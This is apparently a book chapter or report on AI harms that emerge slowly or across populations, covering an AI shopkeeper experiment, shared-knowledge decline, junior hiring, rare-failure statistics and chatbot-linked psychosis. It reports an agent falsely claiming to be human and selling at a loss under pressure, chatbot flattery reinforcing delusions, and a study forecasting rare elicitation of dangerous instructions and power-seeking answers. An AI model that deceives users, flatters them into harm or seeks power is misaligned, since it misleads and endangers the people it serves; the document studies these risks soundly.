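In Helwig's project, the main source of surprises was the agent's own software. When an agent runs a shop, customers are another source. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that the agent could keep notes, search the web and talk to customers over the office chat system. Its instructions were to make a profit.

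In the first phase of Anthropic's experiment with an AI shopkeeper, the agent lost money. Anthropic wrote that staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For the second phase, the company upgraded the model and made other changes, including adding an AI manager named Seymour Cash. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though the results of having a manager were mixed.

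Because the model and the management changed together, the second phase doesn't show which change helped. It also isn't clear that the first shop's losses came from errors building up over the month, since a shop could sell at a loss to a persuasive customer on its first day. Running for a month gave enough people enough time to think of asking for tungsten cubes.

### Which failures need months to appear?

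Developers can reproduce many of these failures without waiting months, because the failures depend on how much text the agent has processed and what it has stored. In one set-up, Wang, Zhang and colleagues joined an average of 128 old conversations end to end instead of waiting for users to write 100,000 tokens, then inserted an instruction and ran the summariser. Dabas and colleagues wrote a user's memories in advance instead of collecting them over half a year. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds completes 10,000 steps in 28 hours, and a developer can run many copies at once.

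Developers can also test safeguards by replaying real sessions. OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. A replay may not produce the same misbehaviour each time, because the model's choices vary and the reconstruction is imperfect, so developers need to run each situation several times.

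Other failures appear only after something outside the agent changes. A supplier switches banks, a password expires, or the one employee who knew about an exception leaves the firm. Developers can simulate such events with invented tools and messages, but only the ones they think of. People also adapt to an agent at their own pace. For example, a customer might discover which excuse gets a discount and tell her colleagues.

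Feedback can also be slow, which weakens the self-correction that makes long runs possible. An agent whose code crashes can try again within seconds, but one that stores a false rule about the firm's annual tax return will use it only once a year, and the tax office may take months more to object. A developer could run the invoice agent through five years of old invoices in a weekend and count how many of the firm's rules it lost, but that test would not show how the agent will handle a change in the tax rules next spring.

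## What harms from AI dependence appear only across a whole population?

Some harms from AI dependence can't be traced to a single mistake, because every user benefits and the harm falls on a wider group, often including people who never use the AI. An overpaid invoice, by contrast, can be traced to one agent and one wrong note. People may come to rely on the same few models and so make similar choices. They may stop contributing to shared resources. Employers may stop hiring the beginners who would have become experts.

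### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked people to write short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Six hundred readers rated 293 stories and found those written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially those by less creative writers. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another, an effect researchers call homogenisation.

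An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. A hundred writers each think up their own premise, and readers rate their stories 5 out of 10 on average. The next year the writers all ask the same chatbot, which has ten good premises and offers each one to ten writers. The average rating rises to 6. But an editor who picks ten of the stories at random for an anthology now gets fewer than seven different premises on average, down from ten. If one writer gave up the chatbot, her rating would fall by a point and the anthology would hardly change. University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* says that writers who learn that AI raises their ratings have a reason to use it more, which may reduce collective novelty further.

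Doshi and Hauser, who first circulated their results in 2023, tested an early generation of models on one brief task. A more recent study in Nature, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise natural science papers that used AI methods, and it identified 310,957. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't.

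To measure breadth, the team placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics are close together, then measured how widely sampled batches of papers spread. The AI papers spread 4.63% less widely than the others, and follow-on engagement between scientists was 22% lower. AI work tended to cluster in the areas with the most data.

This comparison is between AI papers and other papers, so it doesn't establish that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it used to. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, too few to have narrowed it much yet. Most of them used older machine-learning methods rather than chatbots, though a preliminary look at the newest papers gave consistent results. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, though this depended heavily on how scientists used it. The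 two findings are compatible, because a hundred papers could each combine ideas in a new way and still all concern the same well-documented proteins.

### Many decisions from one model

Convergence does more damage when the models make decisions. If five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, all five refuse about one creditworthy applicant in 100,000. If they all buy the same model, they refuse the same 10%, and those people can't borrow from any of them. Each bank's error rate is still 10%, so an audit of any one bank would miss the change. Real banks' mistakes already overlap, so the actual increase in people refused by all five would be smaller.

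*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion using a mathematical model of an AI system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a combined view back to them. Specialised systems, each trained on local or topic-specific data, improved learning in every environment the paper considered. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one subject. A system that updated too quickly could not reliably help. These results show what is possible in a model and don't estimate how much anyone is losing now.

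When most people use a few AI providers, one company's mistake reaches most of its users at once, as happened in April 2025 when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter people.

An outage is easier to notice than flattery, but the harm it does depends on which skills and staff people have already lost. For example, a hospital might use an AI service to write letters to patients. If the service fails for a day in its first month, the clerks who used to write the letters can do so again. If it fails for a day in its fifth year, those clerks may have left and their replacements may never have written a letter, so no letters go out. In the years between, the hospital's records would show a working service. If every nearby hospital uses the same provider, they could all lose the service at once, and none would have trained clerks to lend.

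A hospital that occasionally went a day without AI would learn whether its doctors were losing their skills, but it would also find that it had nobody left to write letters. If this kind of dependence went much further, it would become what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of their institutions.

### Questions that people no longer post

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. For years, anyone with the same question could find the answer by searching. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead gets a reply in seconds, but nobody else can read it, correct it or build on it.

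Two studies found that activity on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with similar ones that ChatGPT should have affected less. An early version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), put the relative fall in weekly posts at 16%. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* found a marked fall in questions on Stack Overflow but no fall in posts about overlapping topics on Reddit, where people go more for conversation.

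The decline has since become far steeper. Programmers posted 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, 99% below the peak in 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). ChatGPT can't explain all of that fall, because the number of questions peaked long before generative AI arrived. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* points this out using the site's own counts.

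In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked which questions disappeared first. They used an AI system to grade 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, as basic, intermediate or advanced. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The losses were concentrated in common topics, where chatbots have had the most material to learn from. The researchers conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first and that harder, less common knowledge persists.

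The second half of that conclusion needs care because these figures are shares of all questions. If advanced questions go from 15% to 54% of the total, their number still falls whenever the total falls by more than about 72%. Counts in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) suggest that Stack Overflow received about 75,000 questions a month in the two years around ChatGPT's release. July's total of 1,442 is 98% lower. Unless the mix has changed drastically again, programmers now post far fewer advanced questions too.

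To see who left, Kim and colleagues also sorted users by whether they had mainly asked or answered questions in the year before ChatGPT. Those who had mainly asked questions began to ask fewer and answer more, but their answers grew more similar to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Those who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers, though askers accepted more of the ones they wrote. So within a year the site was losing work from its most useful contributors as well as questions from beginners.

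Losing easy questions to AI may hurt question-and-answer sites, because an expert who visits to answer something simple may stay to answer something difficult. "The routine questions are what generates traffic," a researcher says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, which adds that AI companies train their models on these sites.

The knowledge may have moved rather than disappeared. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that the decline fits equally well with the same reasoning now taking place in private chats and company wikis. Shared knowledge could even grow if people spend the saved time on harder problems and publish what they learn. But even if no knowledge has been lost, fewer people can reach it, because a student searching the web won't find an answer given in a private chat.

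### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how such a loss could reinforce itself. In their model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. Making an effort to learn produces some of both, but people deciding how much effort to make don't consider how the general knowledge helps others. An AI agent that gives accurate personal advice makes the effort less necessary, so people make less of it and the community gains less general knowledge.

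General knowledge also makes effort more rewarding, because a farmer who understands soil learns more from digging in her own field. As the shared stock of knowledge shrinks, people have even less reason to learn.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how this can become a trap. A hundred farmers each run one crop trial a year and share the result, and a tenth of the findings go out of date every year. The shared stock stays at 1,000 findings, because the farmers add 100 and lose 100. A trial is worth running only while the stock is above 300, since with fewer findings a farmer can't make sense of her own results. Then an AI agent starts telling each farmer what to plant, and its advice is so good that they all stop running trials. Harvests improve at once, but after seven years more than half of the findings are out of date. If the farmers gave up the agent in year ten, they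 would have about 350 findings left and would start experimenting again. If they gave it up in year twelve, they would have about 280, too few to make new trials worth running.

In the full model, collapse happens only if people readily cut their effort and the agent's accuracy passes a threshold. People are generally best off with an agent of intermediate accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help and make collapse less likely. If AI systems can generate some new knowledge themselves, a collapse leaves some general knowledge behind instead of none. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a two-stage remedy in which governments would first suspend such agents until the shared stock of knowledge had recovered, then permanently cap their accuracy.

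That would be a drastic policy to base on a theory that has not been peer reviewed. Collapse can follow from the model's assumptions, but the model does not measure how close any real field is to collapse. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's people all have the same preferences and live in identical generations that never overlap. In reality, people who learned a subject before AI go on teaching it to those who came later, and some people like learning for its own sake. Older teachers would slow a collapse, but they would prevent one only if enough young people learned the subject well enough to replace them.

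### Fewer first jobs

Most experts start in a junior job. A firm that gives a beginner's routine tasks to an AI system saves a salary immediately. It bears only part of the resulting loss of expertise, because the worker it didn't train might have spent most of her career at other firms.

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses its records to follow a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had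 kept pace with the rest, compared with a 15% shortfall in July 2025. The shortfall comes mainly from less hiring, and older workers have no comparable gap.

The 19% is a gap between two groups of jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young people have lost work. Growth in the less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in the more exposed ones, and total employment at these ages fell by only about 2%. A young man who becomes an electrician because he couldn't find work as a programmer widens the gap in two ways, because the more exposed group has one fewer worker and the less exposed group has one more.

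Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the pattern as an early indicator and don't claim that AI caused it. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, then adjusted for other differences between them.

| Adjusted for | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth compared with least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
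| Remote work | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education halves the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt graduate jobs. Or AI may have hurt them because it is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

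In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work rather than AI. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Analyzed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of hires going to juniors. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming statistically indistinguishable from zero.

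AI and remote work are easy to confuse as causes of the fall in junior hiring because they affect many of the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top for both and electricians near the bottom, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical. Remote work could plausibly discourage firms from hiring beginners, who need more supervision and learn more slowly at a distance. The timing also fits, since the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level on the day ChatGPT came out, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* in the newsletter forklightning.

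But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap fell only from 17.9 points to 15.2. They also found declines in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks but not in those where people use it mainly as a helper, and remote work doesn't obviously explain that difference. One study counts young employees, while the other measures the junior share of new hires. Remote work probably explains part of the fall in junior hiring but not most of the payroll gap, and education remains the larger uncertainty.

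Whatever the cause, the effect on expertise will take years to show. A profession that takes on 100 beginners a year, each of whom stays for 40 years, has 4,000 members. If it cuts its intake to 80, after five years it will have 3,900 members but as many with at least ten years' experience as before. The number of experienced people starts to fall only after year ten, and by year twenty it is down by about 7%. If the profession then goes back to hiring 100 a year, the first extra beginners will need ten years to gain that experience.

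Evidence on the same problem in science is mixed. In Hao and colleagues' data, teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams. They also had fewer established scientists, but by a much smaller margin. Yet juniors who used AI were more likely to go on to lead a project. Fewer people may be getting a start in science, though those who get one advance faster.

### Why logs and ordinary trials miss these losses

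An AI company's logs contain only its users' conversations with the product, so they don't show whether programmers have stopped posting questions in public or whether graduates are going unhired.

Randomised trials have a different weakness. They rely on the assumption that people without the AI tool carry on as before. Suppose programmers solve 60% of their problems with help from a public forum. A trial gives 200 of them a chatbot, and those 200 solve 70%. That is too few people to affect the forum, so the trial measures a gain of 10 points, which is correct for those 200.

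Now half of all programmers get the chatbot and leave the forum. They still solve 70% of problems, but the others have fewer people to answer their questions and solve only 45%. A trial on this scale would measure a gain of 25 points, even though the average across all programmers has fallen from 60% to 57.5%. The harm to people without the chatbot makes the chatbot look better. Once everyone has it, there is no comparison group, and the original 60% is known only if someone recorded it.

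### What researchers can still compare

Researchers can look for natural experiments in places or groups that AI reached late or not at all. The early version of the Stack Overflow study compared the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less capable. But people get around access restrictions or use local chatbots instead, and a Russian forum faced other disruptions in 2022 and 2023. These comparisons also go out of date. Han and colleagues list olympiad mathematics among the things AI can now do, so a mathematics forum would be a poor comparison today.

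Staggered adoption works in a similar way. If one region's courts start using an AI system in January and another's in September, researchers can compare the two for eight months. The regions may differ for other reasons, and the method also fails if lawyers in the second region change how they work as soon as they hear the system is coming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention anticipation among the problems with comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Another problem is that the effects of adoption spread through the market to everyone else.

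When no untreated group exists, researchers can compare a group with its own past. Kim and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures any sudden jump away from it and any later change in slope. This assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else important happened at the time. To check the first assumption, Han and colleagues ran part of their analysis on 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift. A projection also becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends. One year of data before ChatGPT may be a fair guide to the year after it, but hardly to 2030. If a harm begins gradually, researchers also have no clear date at which to look for a break.

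Many employment studies compare occupations that AI could affect more with those it could affect less, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes. Because this method measures the difference between the two groups, it would miss a loss that fell equally on both.

Outages may offer one more comparison, because users don't choose when they happen. Researchers could measure how much an outage slows a hospital or a software team. An outage of a few hours would show how much people depend on the service, but not whether they could relearn the work if it stayed off for a year.

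Each of these methods needs records from before people came to depend on AI. Stack Overflow has dated records from 2008 onward, which is one reason it dominates the research on shared knowledge. Few firms record how often senior engineers explain things to junior ones, so anyone who wants to know whether this is becoming rarer will have to start counting while it is still common.

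## Can more users make up for less time?

A popular chatbot gets more use in a day than a thousand trial volunteers could give it in their lifetimes. That much use quickly exposes failures that are rare but could happen to anybody on any day. It helps far less with harms that take months to develop in one person, because a million people who have each used a chatbot for a week include nobody who has used it for three months. More users also bring more coincidences, since some of them would have fallen ill anyway.

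### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in one of every 200,000 messages, at random. If p is the chance of a failure in one message, the chance that n messages contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Messages tested | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 10% |
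| 200,000 | 63% |
| 600,000 | 95% |

Testers who see no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each message has probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in n messages is about e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np reaches 3. After n messages without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that dangerous doses turn up less than once in 200,000 messages, testers need about 600,000 messages without one.

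Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons, who often report a series of operations with no complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3%. That figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that using this limit to label a side effect nobody saw in trials may make it look more common than it is.

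A higher volume of messages solves this kind of problem. A thousand testers who each send 20 messages a day need a month to produce 600,000 messages, while a service that handles a billion messages a day receives that many in under a minute.

The number of messages can mislead, though, if the fault depends on the user. Suppose the dangerous doses go only to people with a rare kidney condition that affects one user in 1,000. If 600 people send 1,000 messages each, there is a 55% chance that none of them has the condition, so 600,000 clean messages would be much weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Even when the failure occurs, somebody has to recognise it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any report of zero harms how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

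### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

Testers can learn more from each message if they measure how close it came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the "elicitation probability", the chance that a particular query produces a particular bad behaviour. If a query asking how to make chlorine gas gets instructions from the model an average of once in 10,000 tries, its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. The researchers estimate this by sending the same query many times and counting the failures or, with less computation, by using the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely it is to write one specific harmful answer.

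To use the method, a developer would first measure this probability for perhaps 1,000 queries. They would then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the average number of queries needed to find one that risky. For the riskiest queries, the points tend to fall near a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to much larger numbers of queries.

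In an invented example, each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros in the odds.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

If the developer sent each of the 1,000 test queries once, every reply would almost certainly be harmless. But according to the forecast, 100,000 queries would probably include one that draws a harmful reply about one time in ten. Small probabilities can also add up across many queries, so a model may give out dangerous instructions even when no single query is likely to extract them.

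To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used as few as 100 of these queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across all settings, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were far off. Underestimates are the worse mistake in a safety test, and the method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

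The method also worked for choices a model makes without prompting from an attacker. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of background instructions and multiple-choice questions in which one answer would, for example, increase the model's power. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

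They tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the original test, but large services handle billions of queries a day. They argue that going further needs only a little more extrapolation, which is plausible if the trend line stays straight.

The larger problem for slow harms is that the method assumes test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of people asking the same kinds of things. A developer can get closer to the real mix by collecting queries from a small early release. But Jones and colleagues note that this "does not handle temporal shifts", and that attackers adapt and users find new uses. They suggest continuously updating the forecasts with live traffic, which would help.

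In week 1, no user sends the messages that a lonely person might send in week 20, such as asking whether to leave her husband because the chatbot understands her better. Replaying earlier users' conversations to the new model would supply some of these messages, but the method would still score one reply at a time. It could forecast how often a model will tell someone to stop taking his medication, but it couldn't forecast how 500 mildly flattering replies will affect him.

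### What aircraft engineers learned about testing

Engineers faced the limits of this arithmetic when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, the system would average 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate well.

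A chatbot can accumulate 10 billion hours of running time, which no test programme could do for a flight computer. If 1.2 billion people used a chatbot for an average of five minutes a day, they would produce 100 million hours of use daily and reach that total in 100 days. However, this can happen only after release, with the public as the test subjects.

Having many users also exposes faults that ordinary debugging would miss. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes tests of a command and control system in which engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the ones that are hard to find. In some other large systems,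 about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fault that rare would still appear about twice a day in a service with 100 million hours of daily use.

A clean record is less reassuring than people tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run without failure for some time, should give it only a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again. More generally, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 12 clean weeks, the chance of reaching week 100 without a failure is 12/100, or 12%.

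Experience with earlier products can justify more confidence, but less than one might hope. By a similar calculation, if five earlier versions of a product all turned out well, the sixth has a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of turning out well too. That assumes the sixth resembles the others in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

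Both papers assume a constant failure rate. If the rate is constant, running 10,000 copies for an hour is as good a test as running one copy for 10,000 hours. Butler and Finelli warn in a footnote that a changing failure rate would make the problem even harder, because engineers would have to estimate the rate separately at each point in a mission, each time putting the system into a state it might have reached by then and testing it from there. A developer can do something like this with an automated agent by filling its memory with six months of notes, but nobody can put a volunteer into the state of having confided in a chatbot for six months.

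Computing has since become much cheaper. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing, so doubts about the test itself mattered more. One doubt concerns the "oracle", the method a test uses to decide whether an output was right. A chemist can tell whether a set of instructions would produce chlorine gas, but if a man has stopped seeing his friends after a year of pleasant evening conversations with an AI, no expert could go through the messages and mark the wrong ones.

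### A million people for a week

Researchers measure exposure in person-time, the number of people multiplied by how long each was exposed. A million people who use a chatbot for one week contribute a million person-weeks, and so do 10,000 people who use it for 100 weeks. The hazard is the chance that the harm begins in a given week for someone who has not yet had it. If the hazard never changed, the two groups would be equally informative.

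If the risk of harm is instead zero for the first 12 weeks of use and one in 10,000 per week after that, none of the million people who stop after a week comes to harm. The 10,000 people who continue for 100 weeks each spend 88 weeks at risk, so about 88 of them come to harm (10,000 × 88 × 1/10,000).

The first result was no cases in a million person-weeks, which by the rule of three gives a reassuring upper limit of 3 cases per million person-weeks. That limit is correct for the first week of use, the only week anybody observed, but the true hazard after week 12 is 100 per million, 33 times higher.

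More users help once the 12 weeks have passed. By the rule of three, about 30,000 person-weeks at risk give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

| People who all start on launch day | Week by which there is a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 100 | 312 |
| 1,000 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 13 |

Increasing the number of users from 100 to 10,000 cuts the wait for the first case from six years to 15 weeks. Increasing it to a million saves only two more weeks, and no further increase can bring the first case forward into week 12.

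According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, risk in publicly reported cases rarely appears at a single tipping point. Some people will also be affected much sooner than others, which is the best argument for testing with more users. If one user in 100,000 reacts within the first week, a million users will produce about ten early cases, while a trial of 1,000 people will probably produce none.

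Delusions seem to vary in how quickly they develop. Allan Brooks was contacting the authorities within nine days. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) presents a Danish psychiatrist's account of a slower case. A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then moved on to deeply personal matters, and over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs.

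A company that saw a few cases like Brooks's in the first two weeks would have good reason to look for slower ones, but it could not estimate from the fast cases how many to expect. People who react within days may be using the chatbot all day or may already be close to a breakdown, while someone who chats for ten minutes every evening may face a different problem.

Rapid growth can also hide a harm that takes time to develop. If a service doubles its users every 12 weeks and nobody leaves, half of its users at any moment joined within the past 12 weeks. In the example above, those people are not yet at risk, so the overall rate of harm is half what long-term users experience. A company can avoid this underestimate by calculating the rate separately for people in their first month, their second month and so on.

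### How many people would have fallen ill anyway?

Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions or hallucinations, was common long before chatbots. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined 44 estimates and estimated 26.6 first episodes a year per 100,000 adults aged 18 to 64.

If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, about 319,000 of them would have a first episode each year at the published rate of 26.6 per 100,000, even if the chatbot had no effect. That is about 6,100 a week. If one user in 1,000 were using the chatbot intensely at the time, intense use would coincide with a first episode about 319 times a year by chance.

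These coincidences make individual cases hard to interpret. Østergaard's patient had no history of drug use and no personal or family history of mental illness. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full time. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, and ChatGPT consistently reinforced the man's beliefs. But he was at an age when first episodes are relatively common. One large study that Jongsma and colleagues cite found 44.2 first episodes a year per 100,000 people aged 18 to 24, compared with 5.5 among those aged 60 to 64.

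For some side effects, drug safety researchers can get around the problem by comparing the number of cases with the number they would expect by chance. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends calculating the expected number from the background rate and the extent of exposure, then repeating the comparison with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten, in case most went unreported. This works well for outcomes that almost never happen otherwise. If a disease normally affects one person in ten million a year, five cases among a million users would be alarming.

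More users can't make up for less time in detecting AI-related psychosis, because psychosis is already too common. The nearly 50 crises that New York Times reporters found are less than 0.02% of the first episodes expected in a year among 1.2 billion people. Even if there were ten times as many, nobody could see an increase in the total, because nobody has counted it.

Suppose somebody did count it, and the chatbot raised the rate by 10%. It would then cause about 32,000 extra cases a year, a very serious harm. Chance alone would move the yearly total by only around 1,000, but to detect the increase, researchers would also have to know what the total would have been without the chatbot. The 95% confidence interval around the pooled rate runs from 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, or 264,000 to 380,000 cases, and an extra 32,000 would fit well within that range. Adding users reduces the effect of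 chance but doesn't narrow the range.

The uncertainty is even wider than the interval. Individual estimates ranged from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in an American study, and nearly four-fifths of the studies in the review came from Europe. Rates also depend on how cases are counted. For psychotic disorders that do not stem from a mood disorder, such as schizophrenia, the pooled rate was 90.9 per 100,000 in studies based on national registers and 17.4 in studies that counted patients arriving at clinics. A researcher who counted cases among chatbot users from a register and compared them with the clinic rate could find a fivefold increase unrelated to the chatbot.

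### Which comparison could show the cause?

Researchers need a comparison group of similar people who did not have the exposure, counted in the same way over the same period. The largest search of hospital records so far lacks such a group. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis.

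Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI for neutral purposes such as looking up recipes. The researchers suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable early in the illness. It could also be that people turn to a chatbot when they are becoming ill, sleeping badly and avoiding their friends. Another 28 patients had delusions involving AI although their notes recorded no chatbot use, so such a delusion doesn't by itself show that a chatbot played a part.

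Of the 28 cases of worsened psychosis, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem were growing at the same time, and the researchers say their design cannot establish causation. They had no count of patients who used chatbots without mentioning it, or of similar people who did not use chatbots.

A randomised trial would deal with most of these problems. A company could randomly give some new users its ordinary chatbot and others a version with a safeguard, such as less flattery, then compare how many people in each group fell ill. The background rate of illness would be the same in both groups apart from chance, so the researchers would not need to know it in advance. Nobody would get a version made deliberately worse, so the trial would also avoid the main ethical objection.

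Detecting a change in a rare outcome requires large numbers of users. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a trial would need about 300,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% difference in first episodes of psychosis. For a 10% difference, it would need about 6.2 million in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could detect either difference, but a trial of 1,000 volunteers could not. More common outcomes need far fewer people. If 5% of users developed a sleep problem each year, about 31,000 in each group would be enough to detect a 10% difference.

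The company would also need to know who fell ill, which its chat records do not reliably show. With participants' consent, researchers could link their accounts to health records. If that proved impossible, they could send everyone in both groups the same questionnaire, though people having a psychotic episode may be the least likely to answer.

Where a trial is impractical, researchers could use staggered adoption, for example by comparing first episodes in two similar countries that received a new memory feature six months apart. The effect would have to be large to show up, because only some people in each country use the chatbot, and fewer use it heavily.

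Researchers could also look at how long after starting heavy use each person had a first episode of illness. If chatbots had no effect and people's reasons for starting were unrelated to their health, these episodes would be spread fairly evenly over the following months. A cluster in the third month would suggest a delayed effect. A cluster in the first few days would be harder to interpret, because the illness may have caused the heavy use.

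All of these designs must run longer than the harm takes to develop, and by then the company may have replaced the model. The company could test a fixed rule, such as a limit on flattery, instead of comparing versions. It would apply the rule to every model one group uses for the next two years.

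## Can simulated users and accelerated tests stand in for months of use?

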